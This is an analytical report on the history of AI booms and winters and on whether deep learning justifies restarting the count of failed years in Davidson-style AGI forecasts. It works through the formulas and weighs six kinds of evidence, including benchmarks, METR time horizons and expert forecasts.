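# Earlier AI booms and the case for treating deep learning as a new regime

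## AI booms and winters since 1956

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, recognising faces or holding a conversation. Researchers usually date the field to a workshop at Dartmouth College, in the United States, in the summer of 1956. Since then it has gone through several booms, each centred on a method or programme from which supporters expected a great deal, and the earlier ones ended in disappointment. The present boom began around 2012 and is based on a method called deep learning.

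Some forecasters estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person at almost any mental task, by counting the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build it. The longer the run of failures, the lower the chance they give to the coming year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting date, since the count reaches 70 failed years by 2026 if it begins at Dartmouth but only 14 if it begins in 2012. A forecaster who starts in 2012 is claiming that deep learning changed the odds so much that the earlier failures hardly matter.

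Deep learning may have begun a new regime that warrants starting the count again. If the same was true of the earlier booms, fresh starts are easy to justify, and a forecaster who made one at every boom would have been repeatedly too hopeful. If it was not, deep learning must have some feature that a careful observer could have found missing in the earlier booms and can find now.

### Four methods

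In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules as symbols, and the program reasons by manipulating them. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023) that all four AI researchers who won early Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, favoured this approach. To program noughts and crosses this way, the programmer represents the board as nine cells and writes rules for which moves are legal and what counts as a win. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. It then works back from the endings to pick the move whose worst outcome is best. It uses only what the programmer supplied and learns nothing from experience. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) describes this kind of search, through a tree of possible states towards a goal, as the central mechanism of early AI.

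During the late 1960s and the 1970s, researchers shifted their effort from improving reasoning to finding better ways to write down knowledge, which led to expert systems. An expert system is a symbolic AI program for one narrow field, with if-then rules taken from human specialists. For example, a program that checks computer orders might have the rule "if the order includes a disk drive and no cable that fits it, then add a cable." A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of the case. When the "if" part of a rule matches, the engine adds the "then" part to the facts and goes through the rules again, since the new fact may trigger another rule.

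Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats this separation of rules from engine as a key feature of the method. It let builders keep the engine and swap the rules. Emycin, for example, was Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, with its rules removed so that other people could add rules from other fields. Adding them was slow because a "knowledge engineer" had to interview specialists, draft rules, run them on test cases and go back to the specialist whenever the program went wrong.

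A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, as it works through examples, instead of following rules written by a person. A single unit can learn to separate two classes. Suppose each card in a pack has two squares, one dark and one light. The dark square is on the left in class A and on the right in class B. The unit receives a 1 for a dark square and a 0 for a light one, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It answers A if the sum is above zero and B otherwise.

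The weights start at 0 for the left square and 1 for the right. A card from class A gives a sum of 0, so the unit outputs B, which is wrong. The correction adds the card's two numbers to the weights, which are now 1 and 1. A card from class B then gives a sum of 1, so the unit outputs A, which is also wrong, and the correction subtracts the card's numbers. The weights are now 1 and 0, and the unit classifies both kinds of card correctly. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024) describes Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a machine of the late 1950s that took its inputs from a 400-pixel camera and adjusted its weights automatically as its operators trained it.

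A single unit cannot learn every classification. It fails, for example, if class A is changed to mean exactly one dark square and class B to mean both or neither. If either dark square alone lifts the sum above zero, the two together lift it further, so no pair of weights works. Adding a middle layer of units solves the problem. One middle unit responds when at least one square is dark, another responds when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second response from the first. The weights in the middle layer are harder to adjust, because the examples give the right answer only for the output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to a solution called back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and changes each weight according to how much it contributed to that error.

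Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A network for photographs takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs the name of an object. Its early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers to larger shapes. AlexNet, a network of this type that Hinton built with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. People usually date the present boom from that result. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also deep neural networks.

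### Booms and downturns

Here, a boom is a period of fast growth in money, people and public expectation around one AI method. A winter is a lasting fall in funding, commercial activity and interest after a boom. The symptoms Senator lists include companies closing their pilot projects, articles appearing on why the technology failed, and researchers replacing "AI" with "decision support" or "optimization" in their grant proposals.

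The last column of the table gives the number of years from Dartmouth to the start of each boom. A forecaster who restarted the count when a boom began would have excluded those years.

| Years | Boom or downturn | Years since 1956 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | Boom: symbolic AI | 0 |
| 1958 | Boom: neural networks, with Rosenblatt's perceptron | 2 |
| 1974–1980 | Downturn, "first AI winter" (disputed) | – |
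| 1980–1987 | Boom: expert systems | 24 |
| 1982–1992 | Boom: Japan's Fifth Generation project | 26 |
| 1986 | Boom: neural networks, with back-propagation | 30 |
| 1987–1993 | Downturn, "second AI winter" | – |
| 2012 onwards | Boom: deep learning | 56 |

These dates are conventional and approximate, and the booms overlap. Rosenblatt's perceptron appeared two years into the symbolic boom, and neural networks regained attention in 1986, just before expert systems began to decline. The Fifth Generation was a national research project, not a method, though it prompted other governments to spend on AI. So a forecaster in the mid-1980s who wanted to restart the count had three candidates.

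The downturns are harder to date. Historians disagree about the one in the 1970s, and Haigh denies that it happened. Nobody seems to doubt the later one, but sources disagree about when it ended. The usual dates are 1987 to 1993, though Senator has it lasting to the mid-1990s. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, which would extend the second winter almost to AlexNet. Attendance at AI conferences gives him some support. In *Between the Booms*, he reports that it peaked in 1986, reached a low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

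The last column helps show how much we can learn from each boom. Restarting the record in 1958 would have discarded only two years of failure, so the perceptron mainly tests whether people could judge a new method soundly. By the 1980s, a restart meant ignoring at least 25 years of work. Restarting in 2012 discards 56 years, more than a restart at any earlier boom would have.

### The 1984 panel and the phrase "AI winter"

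The phrase "AI winter" goes back at least to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Expert systems were booming. Companies were rushing to set up AI groups, government money was pouring in, and a few months of experience was enough to get a well-paid job. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel at the meeting on "The Dark Ages of AI", and the speakers' remarks appeared the next year under the same title (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years and feared that expectations had risen too high.

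McDermott then sketched a worst case for the next five years. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme with self-driving vehicles among its goals, collapses. The Fifth Generation fails and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, funding for anything connected with AI disappears, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. McDermott told the audience that this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some". The phrase, already in use, played on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists expected to follow a nuclear war.

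An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading researchers of the older generation. Schank, also of Yale, was on the panel, but Minsky was not. The panelists McDermott introduced were Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* magazine; Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Schank; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University.

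The same article describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to research funders. Schank thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Large companies had set up AI groups, often staffed by people with little training in the field, and he predicted that these groups would take longer to produce results than their employers expected. The company presidents would then complain about AI to the leaders of the Defense Department, and they had the influence to decide what the government favoured. Schank also recalled that his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not managed to.

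Ohlander was calmer. Besides the worst case, he considered continued growth, a shakeout, and a retreat to the state of affairs four or five years earlier, and he expected government funding to continue for some time. McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version of it was very likely. Yet in Haigh's judgement, by the end of the decade the worst case was happening just as McDermott had described it. The panel is useful evidence of what people could know at the time. Experienced researchers could see the danger from inside the boom and say in some detail how the fall might come, but they disagreed about how likely it was. McDermott was fairly reassuring, while Schank told the audience that a former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming and that he had said yes.

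### AGI, regimes and false starts

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study of how to forecast AGI from past failures to build it, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not count because it could do nothing else. A system that matched an accountant but cost a hundred times the accountant's salary would not count either. Some surveys ask instead about "human-level machine intelligence", and their definitions do not always match Davidson's on breadth or cost.

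A regime is a period of AI research in which a forecaster can treat the yearly chance of reaching AGI as roughly constant, and as different from the chance in the period before. Davidson concedes that a constant chance is unrealistic but uses it as a simplification that makes it possible to count failures. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson takes 1956 as the natural choice. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the study, explains that if nobody seriously tried to build AGI before Dartmouth, its absence before then is hardly informative.

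Davidson also considers 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, for the first digital computer; and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. None of these dates marks the arrival of a new AI method.

A restart moves the start-time to a later date because a new method seems to have changed the odds. Defending one means stretching the reasoning for starting in 1956. People were trying to build AGI between 1956 and 2012, so defenders of a restart must claim that the tools of that period could not have worked, and that trying with them was close to not trying at all. This argument has some merit, since decades of failure to reach the Moon by balloon would be poor evidence about rockets. But an enthusiast for the perceptron in 1958, or for expert systems in 1982, could have argued the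 same way, and only hindsight shows which methods changed the odds.

A false start is a boom that seemed to open a new regime but ended without AGI and without sustained progress towards it by the same method at the time. The qualifier "at the time" is needed because of neural networks. Haigh remarks in *Between the Booms* that computer scientists saw them as old and discredited in the late 1970s, but as new and exciting in the mid-1990s. Deep learning descends directly from them, so someone who restarted the count in 1958, with the perceptron, could claim to have backed the right method. That would have been little help in predicting when AGI would arrive, since 54 years passed without it between the perceptron and AlexNet.

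## What restarting the count does to an AGI forecast

How much restarting the count raises an AGI forecast depends on how much the erased failures had lowered it. Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to anticipate advanced AI, gives a way to calculate this. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, stating how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what probability this person should assign in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

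### From Laplace's rule to a formula

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. His answer is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

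For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success gives a 1/66 chance for 2021, and repeating the calculation for later years gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks that is too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year chance from 91% to 99%.

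His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, his term for the chance of AGI in the first year of the regime. If it is 1/N, the imaginary record has one success and N − 1 failures. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. After n real failures, the record has one success in N + n trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + n).

The chance over several years follows from this. The next year fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The record is then one failure longer, so the year after fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1). In a product of m such fractions, each new numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1) as the chance of m more failures in a row. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of AGI within m years:

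**m / (N + n + m − 1)**

With N = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%. If the regime started in 2000, there were only 20 failed years by the end of 2020, and the probability rises to 16/335, or 4.8%. Both figures match Davidson's table.

The formula assumes one imaginary success, which Davidson calls a "virtual success". The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the starting chance. The general expression for next year's chance is 1/(N + n/v), so with half a virtual success every failure counts double. Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. The chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers 1/600 an overreaction, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 1/105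 too small a change. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which also makes N easy to interpret, because AGI then has an even chance of arriving within the first N − 1 years.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's central value is 1/300, within a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based this on comparisons between AGI and other things people have tried to do. He lists 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failures this list omits, he takes 1/300 as a conservative estimate from this group, equivalent to a 25% chance in the first century of work. Well-known mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he puts the chance of AGI in any year below 1/130.

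He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Even so, he thinks it would be hard to justify anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000. (Epoch AI's guide gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is in fact roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.)

### Davidson's late start

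Davidson dates affordable brain-scale computing to 2000. He relies on an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that matching the brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, which $1 billion could first buy around that year. If AGI needs a machine about as powerful as a brain, failures to build it before then are weak evidence about how likely success has been since.

The table gives his chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, for the two start-times.

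| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Excluding 44 years of failure raises the forecast by seven percentage points in the top row and makes no visible difference in the bottom row. A few decades without AGI are weak evidence to someone who expected it to take about a thousand years, so excluding them barely changes that person's forecast. Davidson concludes that the start date does not matter much for first-trial probabilities below 1/100.

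The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, where moving it to 2000 raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. It also matters more when Davidson counts researchers' work instead of years. The number of researchers has grown fast, so restarting the count discards more failed trials. Moving the start to 2000 then raises his central figure from 8% to 10% and his high figure from 15% to 25%.

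His overall estimate of 8% blends several versions of the framework. The summary gives a late start no weight in the low estimate, 15% in the central one and 80% in the high one. According to a footnote, the 15% applies to a version that counts growth in computing power, in which the regime begins when developers first train a system with as much computation as a brain performs in about two weeks. If the versions that count years and researchers also start in 2000, the central estimate rises from 7.3% to 7.4%, according to another footnote.

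### The choice in 1982

By the end of 1982, early in the expert-systems boom, the count from Dartmouth stood at 26 failures. Suppose a forecaster then wanted the chance of AGI within 20 years, by the end of 2002. With N = 100, the original count gives 20/145, or 13.8%, and restarting the count gives 20/119, or 16.8%. With N = 300, the figures are 5.8% and 6.3%.

So for a forecaster with N = 300, restarting the count in 1982 would have been at most a small mistake. Even discarding the entire earlier record can only return the forecast to its value on the first day of research, which was already low. Under Laplace's rule, the same restart would have raised the forecast from 43% to 95%.

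But people caught up in a boom usually also claim that the new method works, not just that the past should not count. Suppose the forecaster was impressed enough by expert systems to raise the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/50, the highest value Davidson thinks defensible. The formula then gives 20/69, and the forecast rises from 5.8% to 29%.

### Erasing failures and raising the yearly chance

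Two claims went into that 29%. The first is that the failures since 1956 are weak evidence about expert systems. The second is that expert systems have a better chance of leading to AGI in any given year than earlier methods had when they were new. These claims need different evidence, but the word "restart" suggests both, which makes it easy to assume the second after accepting only the first.

Erasing the failures increases the yearly chance of AGI much less than raising the first-trial probability does. At the end of 1982, the chance was 1/326 on the original count. Erasing the failures makes it 1/300, about 9% higher. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/50 then multiplies it by six.

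Showing that the old tools could not have worked is enough to justify erasing their failures, but it leaves open whether the new tools will work. Raising the yearly chance takes evidence about the new method, such as what it can do and how fast it is improving. Davidson deliberately gives his person in isolation no such evidence, because he wants a starting estimate that people can adjust using what they know about AI. A forecaster who moved to a yearly chance of 1/50 in 1982 was making that adjustment, and should have defended it with evidence about the new method.

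Someone who finds the evidence suggestive but not convincing can split their confidence between the two views, much as Davidson does among his versions. Giving a 25% chance that expert systems deserved a fresh start at 1/50, and a 75% chance that nothing had changed, makes the 1982 forecast 11.6%. That is still twice the original figure, and almost all of the increase comes from the possibility that the yearly chance had gone up.

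### The choice in 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, the number of failures will be 70 counting from Dartmouth and 14 counting from 2012. The table shows the chance of AGI in the following 20 years, through 2046, alongside the figures for 1982.

| First-trial probability and count | From the end of 1982 | From the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100, counting from 1956 | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 1/100, with a restart | 16.8% | 15.0% |
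| 1/300, counting from 1956 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 1/300, with a restart | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 1/50, with a restart | 29.0% | 24.1% |

The restart in the last column dates from 2012, so its count already includes 14 failures. It still raises the forecast more than the 1982 restart does, because it erases 56 years rather than 26. With N = 300, however, the increase is less than one percentage point. With half a virtual success, the increase is slightly larger, from 4.3% on the original count to 5.6% after the restart. The large increase again comes from moving to 1/50.

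At that level the erased failures do matter. A forecaster who applied 1/50 to the whole period since 1956 would get 14.4%, compared with 24% with a restart, because a long run of failure lowers a high starting chance more than a low one. So anyone who wants the full 24% must argue both that the yearly chance under deep learning is high and that the 56 years before it are no guide to that chance. Good evidence that deep learning is a different kind of method would support both points, which is why people so often treat them as one.

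Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the version that counts years, with N = 300, the estimate would fall from 4.2% to 2.9%, and nearly all of that drop would come from having 11 years left instead of 16, with very little from the five additional years of failure.

### Are the years alike?

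All these calculations assume that a year of research had the same chance of producing AGI in 1957 as in 2025. One objection is that research accumulates. Nobody could have built AGI with the computers and ideas of 1957, and any chance of building it now depends on work done since then. On this view, it is a mistake to count 1957 as a failed attempt.

Davidson replies that a forecaster who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years can start the count in 1966. He admits that this is not fully satisfactory, since the chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in a single year. He also argues that his results come from the inputs, chiefly the first-trial probability, and that spreading the same beliefs over the years in another reasonable way would change the answer by less than a factor of two. That seems fair for a forecast to 2036, though he himself calls the argument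 inconclusive.

In his remaining reply, he changes the model so that AGI needs several separate parts, each with its own count. The chance of AGI is then tiny at first, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. To keep the comparison fair, he holds the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% for one part, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. The results stay close because the person in isolation knows only that something is still missing, which might be just one part.

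This adequately defends the size of his forecast, but it does not justify restarting the count. In the model with two parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of finishing both within t years is the square of t/(t + 99). That is 4.33% for the 26 years to 1982 and 10.06% for the 46 years to 2002. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 1982, the chance that it arrives in the next 20 years is therefore 6.0%. Restarting both counts lowers this to the square of 20/119, or 2.8%.

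Here the restart cuts the forecast by more than half. In the simple model, a year without AGI only lowers the forecast, so ignoring that year raises it. When AGI has parts, researchers may have finished one of them during a failed year, and a forecaster who restarts the count ignores that progress too. An enthusiast could answer that expert systems inherited the finished parts, or would supply the missing ones faster than older methods had. Either answer depends on what expert systems could do, which the dates alone cannot establish.

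## Six tests for a new regime in AI

People who treat deep learning as a new regime have cited roughly six kinds of evidence. Each suggests a test that someone could have run during an earlier boom. The grouping is this report's own, and none of the people named below sets out all six.

| Test | A method passes if |
|---|---|
| Breadth | it overtakes older methods in several unrelated fields within a few years |
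| Pace | performance on measures fixed in advance rises faster than before |
| Returns to inputs | more computing, data or labour brings predictable gains beyond the demonstration problem |
| Growth of inputs | money, people and computing grow much faster than before |
| Paying use | customers finance a growing share of the work |
| Expert expectation | informed contemporaries expect AGI from the method within decades, taken here as about 30 years |

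*What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short post by Entropic Thoughts, rests its whole argument on breadth, describing how deep learning overtook older techniques in several fields after 2012. Todd (2026) appeals to pace in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds nearly all of them too slow. He also relies on returns to inputs. His earlier case for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 assumed that developers would keep getting gains from four sources: initial training on large datasets, further training by trial and error, more computing when a model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

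Davidson's framework, in his study for Open Philanthropy, accounts for growth of inputs. Counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years raises its estimated chance of AGI by 2036 by a factor of two to four. On paying use, AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost double what forecasters had expected, and Epoch AI suggests this may mean that AI matters more than people thought.

Expert expectations also support the other side. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) cites a March 2025 AAAI survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

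The six tests bear differently on the two claims behind a restart. Breadth is mostly evidence for the claim that the earlier failures are weak evidence, since a method that succeeds where several older ones stalled is probably a different kind of tool. Pace and the two tests about inputs bear more on the other claim, about the yearly chance of AGI. Paying use affects how long the growth can last. Expert expectation is indirect evidence on both claims, and is only as strong as the experts' reasons.

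### Judging dates and the rule against hindsight

A verdict must be based only on what a well-informed observer could have known by the end of the judging year. AlexNet's success 50 years later therefore doesn't count in favor of the perceptron in 1962, and the later collapse of expert systems doesn't count against them in 1984. A promoter's promise is evidence of what people expected, but not of what the method could do. Views that researchers held at the time count even if they appeared in print a year or two later.

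The perceptron's judging date is 1962, four years after its boom began. The date is 1967 for symbolic AI, 1984 for both expert systems and the Fifth Generation, and 1988 for the neural networks of the back-propagation era. Each method still had active supporters and a plausible future at its judging date.

Deep learning is judged at two dates, the end of 2016 and 2026. By 2026 it has had 14 years since AlexNet to build a record, longer than any earlier method had when it was judged, so comparing it with expert systems in 1984 favours deep learning. The 2016 verdict is a check on that advantage, because deep learning was then four years past AlexNet, about as old as the perceptron boom was in 1962 and the expert-systems boom was in 1984.

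### From ImageNet to language

The 2012 result came from a contest that computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had set up without neural networks in mind. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how her team collected 14 million photographs and sorted them into nearly 22,000 categories, with three people checking each photograph. Colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from so many images.

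For the contest, Li used 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Programs were usually scored by top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. Support vector machines, which many researchers then preferred to neural networks, won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, reached 85%, ten percentage points above the 2011 winner. Li was incredulous because most of her colleagues considered neural networks obsolete.

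This is strong evidence of a change in image recognition, because Li had set the benchmark before anyone entered a deep network and older methods had already stalled on it.

AlexNet is weaker evidence of a new idea, because its design differed little from the networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky and Sutskever could train it because graphics chips did the work hundreds of times faster than ordinary processors, and because Li had supplied the photographs. So the failures of the 1990s came largely from running the right method at too small a size. That supports a start date based on affordable computing, like Davidson's date of 2000, at least as well as one based on the arrival of a method.

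Other fields followed quickly. Hinton's group had trained a network to recognise speech in 2009, and the quality of the results surprised him. In the contest results that Entropic Thoughts plots, one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in the autumn of 2016. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that reading comprehension scores rose sharply only after 2016, and that nobody could have predicted this from the speech scores of 2013. By 2018 language models were beating people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

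Deep learning displaced most of the specialised techniques in these fields within about five years. The fields could all be called pattern recognition, but each had its own specialists, who had spent years on techniques that were little use in the others. Deep learning therefore already passed the breadth test in 2016, when developers generally trained a separate network for each job. The case is stronger now that a single large language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about photographs.

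### Pace on fixed measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, one of two general measures researchers now use to follow AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI says the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

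METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

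Progress has outrun at least one careful forecast on this measure. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had more than doubled that record, and by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

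METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. There are also doubts about the scale itself. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Most of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart, but the increase from 40 minutes to 12 hours was not.

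The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

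Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI can replace workers. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. The human times also come from a small, unrepresentative group. These objections mainly affect how a result of "12 hours" translates to office work. They would undermine the pace test only if models were improving much faster on such tasks than on ordinary work, and there is some evidence that they are.

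The latest evidence is METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

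Records of real work also give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore probably shorter than four hours in October, although a model released in February had already reached 12 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap between real work and METR's tasks is growing, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. Even so, OpenAI's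 success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress by any earlier standard.

Individual benchmarks have not stayed difficult for long. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would perform on several difficult benchmarks by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
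|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the same time, had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, so part of the year's apparent gain came almost immediately. Cotra also described METR's own task suite as nearly saturated by March 2026, although METR had introduced the method only in March 2025 and had added tasks in January 2026 (METR 2026).

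Fast gains on a fixed benchmark can also mean that developers are training for it. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts made in advance do not remove this problem, since the forecasters had already allowed for such training.

It is also hard to use these measures to justify a restart in 2012, because neither the index nor METR's chart covers the methods that deep learning replaced. Both show progress speeding up within deep learning, so the comparison with the years before 2012 depends on contests like ImageNet. A forecaster who treated every acceleration as a new regime might now restart in 2024, or in October 2025. After that month, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to a METR investigation described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*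 METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. METR also estimates that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate.

In 2026, deep learning passes the pace test on well-defined tasks. Progress on open-ended work appears slower, though the evidence is recent and comes mostly from AI companies.

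### What experts expect

Current forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace an AI company's programmers | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (even odds) |
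| LEAP expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (median) |
| The same 2,778 researchers | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 (even odds) |

Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the State of AI Report, Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. He objects that nobody can score the 2027 forecast fairly without a definition of AGI. LEAP's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, and its median date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* summarises the survey that the researchers answered. Questions about tasks and occupations should produce similar dates, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart, which is a reason to distrust any single date from a survey.

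It is clearer that the expected dates are moving closer. The 2047 date is 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey a year before. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has a stake in the matter and has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI seriously. But the record does not support dismissing company leaders altogether, since Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.

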